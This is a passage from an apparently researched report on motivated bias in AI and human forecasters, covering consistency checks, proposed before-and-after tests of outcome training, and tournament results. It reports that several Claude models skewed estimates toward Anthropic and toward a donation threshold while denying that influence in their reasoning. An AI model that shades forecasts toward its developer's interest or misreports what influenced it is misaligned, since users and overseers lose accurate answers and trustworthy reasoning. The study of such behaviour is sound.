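The Donation Bet is artificial, and a model might reasonably take it for an attempt at manipulation. The question about the AI bubble is closer to something a user might ask. Betley and colleagues used three wordings of it and collected a thousand answers for each combination of wording and company. They compared the average answer when the user was considering the model's own developer with the average for five other AI companies.

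An investment in a particular company might lead a model to treat the question as one about that company's prospects, which would be a legitimate reason for its answer to differ. A second task, the AGI Tweet, avoids this problem. The user shares a post in which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argues that they will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The researchers add a mention of one AI company at the end of the post. The user then asks for the probability that any company will reach AGI through language models within about ten years, so the company mentioned shouldn't affect the answer.

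The table gives the differences in percentage points. A lower probability of a crash and a higher probability of AGI through language models both favour the developer.

| Model | Probability of a crash, own developer compared with others | Probability of AGI through language models, own developer compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | slightly higher |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | about +3.2 |
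| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | similar to Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | no bias | no bias |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about +1.2 | about −3.9 |

The Claude models' answers favoured Anthropic, the GPT models' answers were neutral, and Gemini's were slightly unfavourable to Google. For the Claude models, the effect on the crash question had the same direction in all three wordings. The AGI Tweet results varied more between wordings. Gemini's difference came mainly from the most casual wording, and Opus 4.6's small effect came almost entirely from the plainest one.

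These effects are small compared with the roughly 20 points that one added sentence about the facts could produce in *OptimismBench*. They would also provide only a weak training signal. If the whole difference were an error in the answers about Anthropic, 6.5 points would add about 0.004 to the expected Brier score, and 3.2 points would add about 0.001. For events with an even chance, it would take about 60 resolved questions that mention Anthropic for the average correction to the larger bias to be as strong as the noise from the outcomes, and about 240 for the smaller bias.

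### What the models disclosed

A user could allow for a bias if the model admitted it in its written reasoning. To check for this, Betley and colleagues had another model sort the reasoning into four main groups, according to whether it admitted a bias, mentioned a possible one, did not mention one, or denied any bias.

Bias can't be detected from a single answer, so the researchers calculated what share of the answers must have been biased to produce the overall pattern. If 50% of answers would fall on the good side without bias and 90% did, the share is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. They then assumed that the biased answers were the most candid ones on the good side, which gives the model the benefit of the doubt.

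In the Donation Bet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often admitted that they were aiming for the good donation, while the Claude models usually denied that it influenced their estimates. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a reason to keep its estimate below 40 million spots. A summary of its reasoning shows the estimate falling from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the model repeatedly said it was giving an honest figure. In their final answers to the user, nearly all the models did not mention whether the donation had influenced them.

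Claude was more forthcoming about the AI bubble. It often wrote in its reasoning that Anthropic had made it and that this was a conflict of interest, but it rarely acknowledged any effect on its estimate. Gemini sometimes discussed Google's strengths and weaknesses in its reasoning, which is enough to explain why it differed on this question and would at least alert an attentive reader. In the AGI Tweet, the models hardly ever mentioned a possible bias.

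For closed models, the researchers mostly had to work from summaries of the reasoning. They did examine the full text for Claude Opus 4.8, which in the Donation Bet was less candid than the summaries and contained no admission of bias. The summaries sometimes linked the threshold to the estimate more openly than the full text probably did.

Asking a forecaster whether a stake influenced it is therefore no substitute for comparing its answers. It is unclear whether models that deny this influence are being dishonest. Betley and colleagues think that a model may intend to be unbiased but be unable to notice that it is failing, or that earlier training may have penalized admitting bias.

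### Why the results do not rank the models

Betley and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT models are unbiased and Claude models are not. They tried out most of their tasks on Claude models first, and chose tasks partly because those models showed an effect. A model may also pass a test because it has no preference about what is at stake. GPT-5.5, for example, might give neutral answers about the AI bubble because it has no preference for OpenAI, but still skew an estimate in favor of something it does prefer.

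In another test, the user asks the model to choose at random between two leisure activities, and the researchers compare its choices with ratings it gave earlier. Without tools, GPT-5.5's supposedly random choices correlated at 0.82 with its ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias on this task when they reasoned at maximum length.

If an outcome-trained forecaster gave the same answer about the AI bubble whichever company the user mentioned, training might have removed a bias, or the model might never have had it.

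### Three kinds of influence

A model's answers may depend on how welcome an outcome is even when nobody in the conversation has a stake in it, as with a stranger's chance of passing an exam. This possible effect is separate from those of the two kinds of stake described earlier, in the outcome and in the forecast, and experiments change something different to test each one.

| Design | What changes between prompts | What it measures |
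|---|---|---|
| *OptimismBench* | whether the question is about success or failure | the effect of wording, mixed with how welcome the outcome is |
| *Framing QA* | which answer the question suggests, and how | the effect of wording |
| AI Bubble | the company in which the user may invest | the effect of a link to the model's developer |
| AGI Tweet | the company mentioned in a post | the effect of a link to the model's developer |
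| Donation Bet | which estimates lead to the good donation | the effect of a stake in the forecast |

The stakes in the outcome barely change between the AI Bubble prompts, although the task looks like a test of them. A crash would hurt Anthropic whether the user was considering investing in Anthropic or in OpenAI. The possible consequence of the forecast does change, because a high probability of a crash might discourage the user from buying a share of Anthropic. The developer's name might also affect the answer simply by association, and the AGI Tweet, which involves no investment, gives some support to that reading.

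The user's own stake hardly varies either. In every version that mentions a company, she is a possible investor who needs the bubble to last, so comparing companies cancels out any effect of her hopes. The researchers also asked the question without an investor, but their measure of bias doesn't use those answers. Phan and colleagues compared answers with and without an investor, and found that models also lowered their estimates of a crash for a user who would profit from one. The extra ten points for an investor with her savings in a company are therefore the effect these experiments measure least directly.

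Outcome training also can't target these biases directly, because a trainer can't score a model on these questions now. No one will count the giraffes' spots, the student and her exam are fictional, and the question about the bubble takes five years to resolve. Training would shrink the biases only if something the model learned from other questions carried over.

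## Before-and-after tests of trained forecasters

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same model paired prompts before and after outcome training. A search of preprints and the web on 4 December 2026 found no published test of this kind, but it used only three queries and may have missed one.

Other researchers could run a before-and-after test without training anything, because Chandak and colleagues' final model, OpenForecaster-8B, and its starting point, Qwen3-8B, are both public. Cho and Koshiyama measured the Skew of Qwen3-8B but did not test OpenForecaster-8B. For now, the closest results for an outcome-trained forecaster come from consistency checks, which test whether a model's answers to related questions fit together.

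### How consistency checks work

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks based on the rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Another is that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, so a company can't be more likely to survive and double its sales than to survive. A language model writes the related questions, and the forecaster answers each one separately.

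The checks don't require outcomes, so researchers can use them on events that are years away. Paleka and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

Their main measure, the *arbitrage* score, is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 50% chance of survival and a 60% chance of failure, and will buy bets at those prices. A bettor could sell it one bet on each outcome for a total of $1.10 and would have to pay out exactly $1. Paleka and colleagues assume a market in which prices move as the bettor trades, which makes the profit smaller. If a is the forecast for an event and b is the forecast for its negation, the score is

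−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60%, which should sum to 100%, score about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Forecasts of 50% and 70% score 0.043. Near 50%, the score is roughly the square of the gap between the sum and 100%, but the same gap raises the score more when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057.

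Paleka and colleagues base their *frequentist* score on an imagined forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event happens. Chance alone would make its forecasts slightly inconsistent. The score is how many standard deviations the real forecasts are from consistency, scaled so that it doesn't depend on the number of simulations.

Neither score shows the direction of the error. Forecasts of 50% and 70% get the same score as forecasts of 50% and 30%, although the first pair adds up to more than 100% and the second to less.

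Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. They also built a system that revised a model's forecasts to make them agree with one another. The revised forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to revise them, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

### Consistency before and after outcome training

Chandak and colleagues ran the 2028 benchmark on Qwen3-8B and OpenForecaster-8B without giving either model news articles. A, B and C in the table are events, P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens, and lower scores are better.

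| Check | What must hold | Arbitrage before | Arbitrage after | Frequentist before | Frequentist after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.198 | 0.271 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.131 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
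| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.234 | 0.202 |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B \| A) = P(A and B) | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.227 | 0.222 |
| CondCond | the same rule for A, B and C | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
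| ExpEvidence | P(A) is the average of P(A \| B) and P(A \| not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.240 | 0.195 |
| Average | | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.172 | 0.165 |

The arbitrage score improved on nine of the ten checks and the frequentist score on seven. The largest improvements were on the "And" and "Consequence" checks, which mostly test whether the model gives a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one.

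On average, the arbitrage score improved by 15% and the frequentist score by 4%. The main text of the paper gives 44% and 19%, but the ten rows average to the smaller figures, which also appear in *OpenForecaster*, the researchers' blog post about the model. The abstract of *Curating the Future*, a 2026 conference version of the paper, mentions the improved consistency but not the worse result on negation.

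Two of the checks measure framing effects directly, and they moved in opposite directions. If one forecast in each pair were 50%, the arbitrage scores would correspond to these gaps:

- between two wordings of the same event, 17 points before training and 14 points after it;
- between an event and its negation, 20 points before training and 24 points after it.

These results are weak evidence about wording, partly because Chandak and colleagues give no margins of error. The two scores also come from the same forecasts, so their agreement on negation is not independent confirmation.

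Random variation between answers also complicates the comparison. If a model's answers to an identically worded question have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, comparing single answers to two wordings would give an arbitrage score of about 0.02 even without a framing effect, which is as high as OpenForecaster-8B's score for paraphrases. The improvement on paraphrases could therefore reflect less random variation in the model's answers rather than less sensitivity to wording.

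Chandak and colleagues don't explain why the model did worse on the negation check. One possible reason is that almost all the training questions were open-ended, so the model rarely practised the yes-or-no format that the check uses. Another is that the reward scored each answer separately, without comparing an event's probability with that of its negation. More extreme forecasts could also worsen the scores, since both measures penalize gaps more heavily near 0% and 100%, but then results on most of the other checks should have worsened too.

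It is also unclear whether OpenForecaster-8B now overstates the probabilities of both an event and its negation or understates both. Running *OptimismBench* on it would help, since Skew keeps the sign of the error.

### Why coherence is necessary but not sufficient

A user's hopes can affect an incoherent model's forecast through the question she chooses to ask. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of survival, and a model answers 60% whether it is asked about survival or failure. An investor will probably ask whether the company will survive, and a short seller whether it will fail. Each gets an answer ten points too favourable, even if neither mentions a stake. A model must therefore be coherent for users' hopes to have no influence on its forecasts, although an incoherent model could still pass a narrower test that changes the stake and keeps the wording fixed.

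A model whose probabilities are coherent can still show a desirability effect. If it puts the chances of survival and failure at 50% each when a neutral user asks, and at 60% and 40% when the investor asks, it could pass all ten checks in both conversations, because optimistic estimates can still follow the rules of probability.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) show in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that logical consistency does little to guarantee accuracy. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast real events and related events that another model had written. Moving each group of forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%.

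Yuan and colleagues use an election to illustrate the problem. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts can't both be right, because a five-point win is also a one-point win. Changing both to 45% makes them consistent, but if 40% was correct, the first forecast is now five percentage points too high.

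They also tried Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts probabilities using a curve fitted to past outcomes. The Brier score got slightly worse, and violations of the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100% rose by 28%. Fitting forecasts to outcomes therefore doesn't automatically make them coherent.

A direct penalty for inconsistency worked much better. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of questions and revise them. The training used the Brier score plus penalties for inconsistency and for departing from the original forecasts. The typical inconsistency between the forecasts for an event and its negation fell from about 22 points to about 7, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%.

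This result can't be attributed to outcome training alone. It also comes from comparing GPT-5.1 with a separate model that corrects it, rather than comparing one model before and after training. The inconsistency penalty wouldn't detect the investor's extra ten points if those points shifted every forecast in the group coherently.

### Changing the stakes and training for stability

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) used the design closest to the missing test. They turned 200 records from 20 public data sets into short descriptions. One describes a student who has passed none of her first nine courses and asks the model how likely she is to drop out. In a new conversation, the model gets the same description along with the costs of a mistake, such as 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout. It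 must then give the probability again and decide whether to intervene.

The consequences are good reasons to intervene at a lower probability, but they are not evidence about the student. They still shifted the probability stated by six small models, which answered without written reasoning, by 16 to 24 points after allowing for random variation.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to repeat the probability it had given when the costs were not mentioned, and to choose the action that followed from that probability. The shift fell to between 2 and 12 points. Describing the costs in an unfamiliar way added at most two points to the shift, but the shift was two to three times as large on unfamiliar subjects as on those used in training.

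So training can make probabilities less sensitive to stakes, and some of the improvement carries over to new subjects. But this training directly rewarded the model for staying close to its own earlier estimate. Training on resolved outcomes doesn't, so it might not have the same effect. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so it doesn't show whether the models became more pessimistic or more hopeful about the student when dropping out had higher stakes.

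Yamin and colleagues' allowance for random variation would be useful in other tests. They compare one answer given with the costs to the average of five given without them. If σ₁ is the standard deviation of repeated answers with the costs and σ₂ is the standard deviation without them, a model that ignores the costs would still show an average absolute difference of about

√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5).

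If both standard deviations are ten points, this comes to 8.7 points. An unsigned test that isn't corrected for it would show a stake effect in a model that has none. A signed average doesn't need the correction, because random increases and decreases cancel out.

### A test that could separate the two answers

A direct test could use resolved questions on matters where a user might plausibly have a stake, such as whether a company will meet its sales target. The events must have happened after the training data of both models ends. The trained and untrained models would each answer every question in six versions:

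| User's stake | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| gains if the company meets its target | Will it meet the target? | Will it miss the target? |
| gains if the company misses its target | Will it meet the target? | Will it miss the target? |
| none | Will it meet the target? | Will it miss the target? |

The stake should reveal as little as possible about the outcome, so the user who hopes for success could have inherited her shares instead of choosing them, and the user who hopes for failure could have inherited shares in a competitor. The prompts without a stake should contain an irrelevant remark of the same length, as Yamin and colleagues' prompts did when they left out a cost. Researchers would need to sample many answers to each prompt, as Betley and colleagues did.

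Researchers would subtract each answer about missing the target from 100 to get the implied probability of meeting it. They would then average this with the answer about meeting the target, which gives one forecast for each stake. A desirability effect would raise the forecast for the user who hopes for success and lower it for the user who hopes for failure. If both forecasts fell, as in the screening by Phan and colleagues, mentioning a stake would have an effect unrelated to what the user wants. The difference between the two probabilities before averaging separately measures the framing effect.

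Suppose that 40% of the companies meet their targets and that outcome training uses only prompts without a stake. The two possible results would look like this:

| User's stake | Before training | After training, if it removes the effect | After training, if it corrects only the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopes for success | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| none | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| hopes for failure | 40% | 40% | 30% |

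The neutral forecasts are identical in both cases, so an ordinary forecasting test would give both models the same score. The average over all three users is also 40% in both cases.

The differences between users don't depend on the outcomes, but researchers still need resolved questions to confirm that training improved the forecasts and to determine which users received the more accurate ones.

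Researchers should also measure differences in log-odds, because a shift can shrink in percentage points without the model becoming less biased. If a stake in the outcome moves a forecast from 50% to 60%, it multiplies the odds by 1.5. If training lowers the neutral forecast to 10%, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises it only to 14.3%, a shift of 4.3 points.

Levy rewarded a control model only for correct formatting. A similar control would show whether the outcomes caused any improvement. If the control lost its desirability effect too, something other than the outcomes would be responsible.

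The test also needs a starting model with a clear desirability effect. If researchers choose the model because it showed a large effect in screening, they should use new questions for the test. An unusually large result is often partly luck, so if the screening result served as the baseline, the effect could appear to shrink even without training.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose that mentioning a stake raises a model's forecasts by three points on average, and that the shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of eight points. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% *power*. In the usual formula, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of questions needed is

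(1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 ÷ 3)² ≈ 56.

This assumes that the questions are independent and that the spread is eight points. Eight points is reasonable because, in Cho and Koshiyama's main test, the standard deviation of Skew across scenarios ranged from 6.4 to 11.9 points, depending on the model. With a spread of 12 points, the test would need about 126 questions. Sampling more answers per prompt can reduce only the part of the spread that comes from random variation in the answers.

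Detecting the same three-point bias through Brier scores takes far more questions. Suppose that every event has a true probability of 50%, that an unbiased model reports 50%, and that a biased one reports 53%. If the event happens, the biased model's score is better by 0.0291. If it doesn't happen, the score is worse by 0.0309. On average, the biased model is worse by 0.0009, while the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.03. The same formula gives

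(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 ÷ 0.0009)² ≈ 8,700.

The Brier comparison needs more than 150 times as many questions because random variation in the outcomes obscures the effect. Paired prompts avoid this problem because they share the same outcome. Events with a true probability of 10% are more predictable, but the Brier comparison would still need about 3,100 of them. Turtel and colleagues tested their forecaster on 1,265 questions. At a true probability of 50%, that is enough for the Brier comparison to detect a bias of about eight points, even if every prompt contained the stake.

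The 56 questions are enough to detect a three-point effect in one model. Comparing the trained and untrained models takes more questions because both measurements are uncertain. If the shifts in the two models vary independently, each with a spread of eight points, detecting a three-point change between them takes about 112.

Showing that training has removed the effect is harder still. With 56 questions, the margin of error is about two points, so a measured effect of zero would be compatible with a remaining bias of one or two points. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 250 questions. With two models, six versions of each question and ten answers to each version, that is 30,000 answers, far fewer than the more than two million that Chandak and colleagues sampled to train OpenForecaster-8B.

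## People and deployed systems that are scored repeatedly

Until someone runs a before-and-after test, the closest long-running evidence comes from forecasters who are already scored regularly, such as people in experiments and tournaments, weather services, and AI systems that compete in public. Sports fans are a good first case because they care about the result and learn it within days.

### Football fans over a season

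*Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) followed fans of American football through the 17 weeks of the National Football League's 2008 season. Each week, the fans predicted the winner and the final margin of every game played on Sunday or Monday. They earned $3.50 minus 25 cents for each point of average error in the margins, and the most accurate fan of the week won $50. A website showed everyone's earnings. The analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys.

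These fans picked their favourite team to win about 69% of the time, although those teams won exactly half their games. They picked other teams to win about 50% of the time. The bias shrank and then grew again, and it was clearly present in every week of the season.

Over the season, the fans' picks for their favourite team's games became more strongly correlated with the results, so their discrimination improved even though their optimism persisted. The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence for the bias, because when Massey and colleagues analysed the predicted margins instead of the picks, they still found optimism but no improvement in accuracy.

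Desire seems to be at least part of the cause. The researchers asked half the fans each week how much they wanted their team to win, and stronger desire was associated with more optimistic picks, even after controlling for the teams' strength and the fans' familiarity with them. The bias was largest in close games. When the bookmakers' expected margin implied an even chance, fans picked their favourite team about 70% of the time. Krizan and Windschitl had found little evidence of this effect in earlier experiments, but many of those relied on weak desires, such as the hope of winning $5.

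When games are close, a small shift in belief can change many picks, because a fan whose estimate moves from 49% to 51% changes her pick. A 20-point difference in picks therefore doesn't imply a 20-point difference in probabilities.

The payments also did little to discourage the bias. The fans predicted about 14 games a week, and their favourite team played in at most one of them. Overestimating that team by four points raised the average error by less than 0.3 points, which cost the fan about seven cents. Outcome training likewise does little to discourage a bias that affects few forecasts, because the bias barely changes the average score.

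### Paying fans more for accuracy

Perhaps the fans didn't believe their own predictions and gave up a few cents out of loyalty. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real*, tested this by promising 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of one game. For 407 of them, the game involved their favourite team. The others predicted a game between two teams that were neither their favourite nor their least favourite.

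If a fan's team has a 40% chance of winning, picking it instead of the opponent costs her an average of $1 when a correct pick earns $5, and $10 when it earns $50. Yet 81.0% of fans picked their own team with the $5 reward, and 75.7% did so with the $50 reward. The bookmakers favoured the fan's own team in only about 55% of cases, so many fans still picked the weaker team when $50 was at stake.

The fall from 81.0% to 75.7% was not statistically significant. Its margin of error is about eight points, so the larger reward could have removed anywhere from none to half of the excess over 55%. Even a real fall would be hard to interpret because, as Massey and colleagues point out, a fan might bet against her team to soften the disappointment of a defeat. Such a bet would be a form of insurance, which can also lead an investor to understate her company's chances under a scoring rule.

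Simmons and Massey also looked separately at the 313 people who seemed to mean what they predicted. These participants said they believed their pick and would be surprised if it lost, gave it more than a 50% chance, and rated themselves extremely motivated to be accurate. The bias was smaller in this group but still clear, including among those offered $50. Loyalty may explain some of the optimistic picks, but probably not all.

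Each fan made one paid prediction, so this experiment tested the size of the reward, not the effect of repeated feedback. The researchers paid fans for a correct pick rather than an accurate probability. They asked for probabilities afterwards, without payment, and average confidence in the chosen team was almost the same with either reward. So neither football study tested people with a strong stake who received a proper score for their probabilities.

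### Training and feedback in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments use proper scores, but on questions that seldom affect the forecasters personally. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report two years of experiments in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Participants forecast 199 outcomes in world politics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. They could update each forecast until its question closed.

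The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The most effective training was a 45-minute course in probability. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. In the second year, they put the 60 best performers from the first year, whom they called *superforecasters*, into five teams of their own.

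The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. It covers only questions open for at least a month. The scores run from 0 to 2, twice the usual scale, and lower is better.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
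| Teams without training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training and teamwork improved both calibration and discrimination. The superforecasters did best by a wide margin, and their results did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if luck had put them at the top. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

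It is unclear how much of this came from regular scoring, because every participant could see a personal Brier score, leaving no unscored group for comparison. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis, also questions the conclusions about teams and training. It estimates each person's underlying ability from the forecasts and finds a different relationship between ability and accuracy than the original paper inferred.

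Participants had unusually little incentive to bias their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues paid everyone who made enough forecasts $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. Leaderboards gave participants a reason to want good scores, and most had nothing to gain from a particular answer to a question about Italy.

A desirability effect could still have gone unnoticed. The published calibration graphs count a forecast as correct if the outcome the forecaster considered more likely happened, so overconfidence in a hoped-for ceasefire looks the same as overconfidence in a feared coup.

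### Rain forecasts and the people who watch them

Weather forecasters see how their forecasts turned out every day. Mellers and colleagues cite research showing that meteorologists are well calibrated when they predict rain, as are expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also get quick, unambiguous feedback. Commercial weather providers get the same feedback, but they also need to attract an audience.

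In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with the weather at 42 locations between November 2004 and January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. The average same-day forecast was a 23.2% chance of rain, and it rained 18.0% of the time. In the warmer half of the year, the average same-day forecast was 26.2%, and it rained 17.6% of the time.

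One explanation, from the statistician Nate Silver (quoted in Sharp, 2012), is that people don't mind a forecast of rain on a day that turns out fine but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that if its rain forecasts were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble."

Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's meteorologists changed a description such as "partly cloudy" rather than the probability itself, and software then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry, so the software may have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent. Their information about the procedure also came from Rose, who designed software for the channel. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix a tool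 whose errors don't bother its customers.

Later data complicate the story about viewers. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) uses almost 13 million forecasts collected from three providers between 2008 and 2010. In the warmer months, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts averaged 22.5% and it rained 21.8% of the time, compared with 26.2% and 19.8% in the earlier study. The next-day bias in the colder months had grown from about one percentage point to three. Across all forecasts up to nine days ahead, however, the channel's average was slightly too low. Bickel and colleagues report separately that when the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain in the southeastern states, it rained about 17% of the time.

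The two studies cover different places, and the later one leaves out same-day forecasts, where the original bias was largest. Still, viewers presumably disliked unexpected rain as much in 2010 as in 2005, so if their complaints had been the whole cause, most of the bias should have remained. A change of software or embarrassment over a published check could explain the improvement more easily, though neither study tests this.

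The official forecasts also had errors. The National Weather Service's three-day forecasts for the colder months gave an average 16.8% chance of rain, but it rained 21.8% of the time. Some of this gap comes from how the agency displayed its forecasts. Its web page didn't show a 0% chance of rain and usually didn't show a 10% chance, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. A correct forecast of 10% that was left blank would therefore appear ten points too low.

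The wet bias had little effect on the channel's overall score. Reporting 20% when the true probability is 5.5% adds 0.021 to the expected Brier score. Forecasts of 20% made up 28% of the same-day total, so correcting them would have improved the average score only from 0.095 to about 0.089. A forecaster can keep a good overall score for years despite a large bias at one end of the scale, particularly if no one acts on the scores. A model trained on outcomes is less free to keep such a bias because training adjusts it directly according to its score, but a leftover reward for pleasing users would give it an incentive much like the one Silver describes.

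### How far people are a guide to models

A model might lose its bias through outcome training even though fans stay optimistic. A football team plays about 16 games in a season. If a fan predicts 11 wins and the team gets 8, the difference could easily be bad luck, since the number of wins in 16 even games has a standard deviation of 2. Most fans have presumably watched earlier seasons, but nobody has compared their predictions with the results and told them how often they were wrong. Massey and colleagues accept that more explicit feedback might reduce the bias. Outcome training could provide that feedback by pooling thousands of results, which no fan can do, as long as the questions include stakes.

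People also have motives that a payment cannot remove. A fan may enjoy feeling hopeful in the week before the game or feel disloyal if she picks the opponent, and a $50 payment may not outweigh those feelings. A model in training has no such competing reward unless its developer supplies one.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether language models respond to motivation as people do. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, they took four political experiments that had 8,558 human participants and repeated them on ten models from five families. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law. Telling some of them beforehand that they would later have to justify their party affiliation made them more likely to side with their party. The models read the same material and rated their support for the policies, without being told to play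 a Democrat or a Republican.

The models' answers did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions by average support and compared the models' rankings with the human ones, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Individual models' average correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and only three of the 22 correlations were statistically significant. Pate and colleagues could not make another 18 comparisons because the models declined to answer too often, which is why Claude 4.5 Haiku is missing from all four studies.

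This is good evidence against assuming that models copy human motivated reasoning in detail, but much weaker evidence that they have no motivated bias. A reminder about party loyalty may give a model no stake in the answer if it has no party. The experiments measured opinions and the perceived strength of arguments, not probabilities, and most of the models were small or old by 2026. A model that doesn't resemble people can also still favour its developer or a good cause, as several did in the experiments by Betley and colleagues.

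### AI forecasters in competition

Language models now compete with the best human forecasters. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether American states or EU countries would restrict data centre construction.

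The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity means "statistically indistinguishable". A test can fail to find a difference because the forecasters are equally good or because it has too few questions to separate them. The newsletter also compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches because the best human forecasters don't necessarily enter.

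These successes are evidence about outcome training only if the systems received it, and the public accounts of most of them contain no mention of it.

| System | Result | Reported training |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Liang's bot | first, Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | uses general language models; no outcome training reported |
| second-placed AI, not named in the report | second, Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | uses general language models; no outcome training reported |
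| FutureSearch | fifth, Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | uses general language models; no outcome training reported |
| Preseen | third, Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | not stated |
| Mantic | ahead of the crowd and most professionals, Metaculus Cup, autumn 2025 | no fine-tuning |
| AI systems on ForecastBench | parity with superforecasters, July 2026 | not stated |

Mantic wrote in a March 2026 post for Thinking Machines that its 2025 tournament results came from models without fine-tuning, and that the most successful method until then had been to give an off-the-shelf model well-chosen research. Mantic had trained a forecaster on outcomes by the time of the post, but it didn't say there whether it would enter that forecaster in later tournaments.

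Liang's winning bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He told the Hindustan Times that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the bot. That budget makes large-scale reinforcement learning unlikely, but he could have done a small amount of fine-tuning.

Outcomes can still shape a system whose model stays the same. Developers give their systems old news, compare the forecasts with what happened, and change the instructions or sources before trying again. This selects for accuracy much as outcome training does, and it has the same limitation. If the old questions include no users with a stake in the answer, such as investors, developers won't see how their instructions work for such users.

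Tournament questions also leave out other features of her situation. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead, whereas an investor may need to know whether a company will survive for years. Her question may also be conditional, such as whether the company would survive if a larger competitor entered the market. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute had run about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and were working on a new benchmark.

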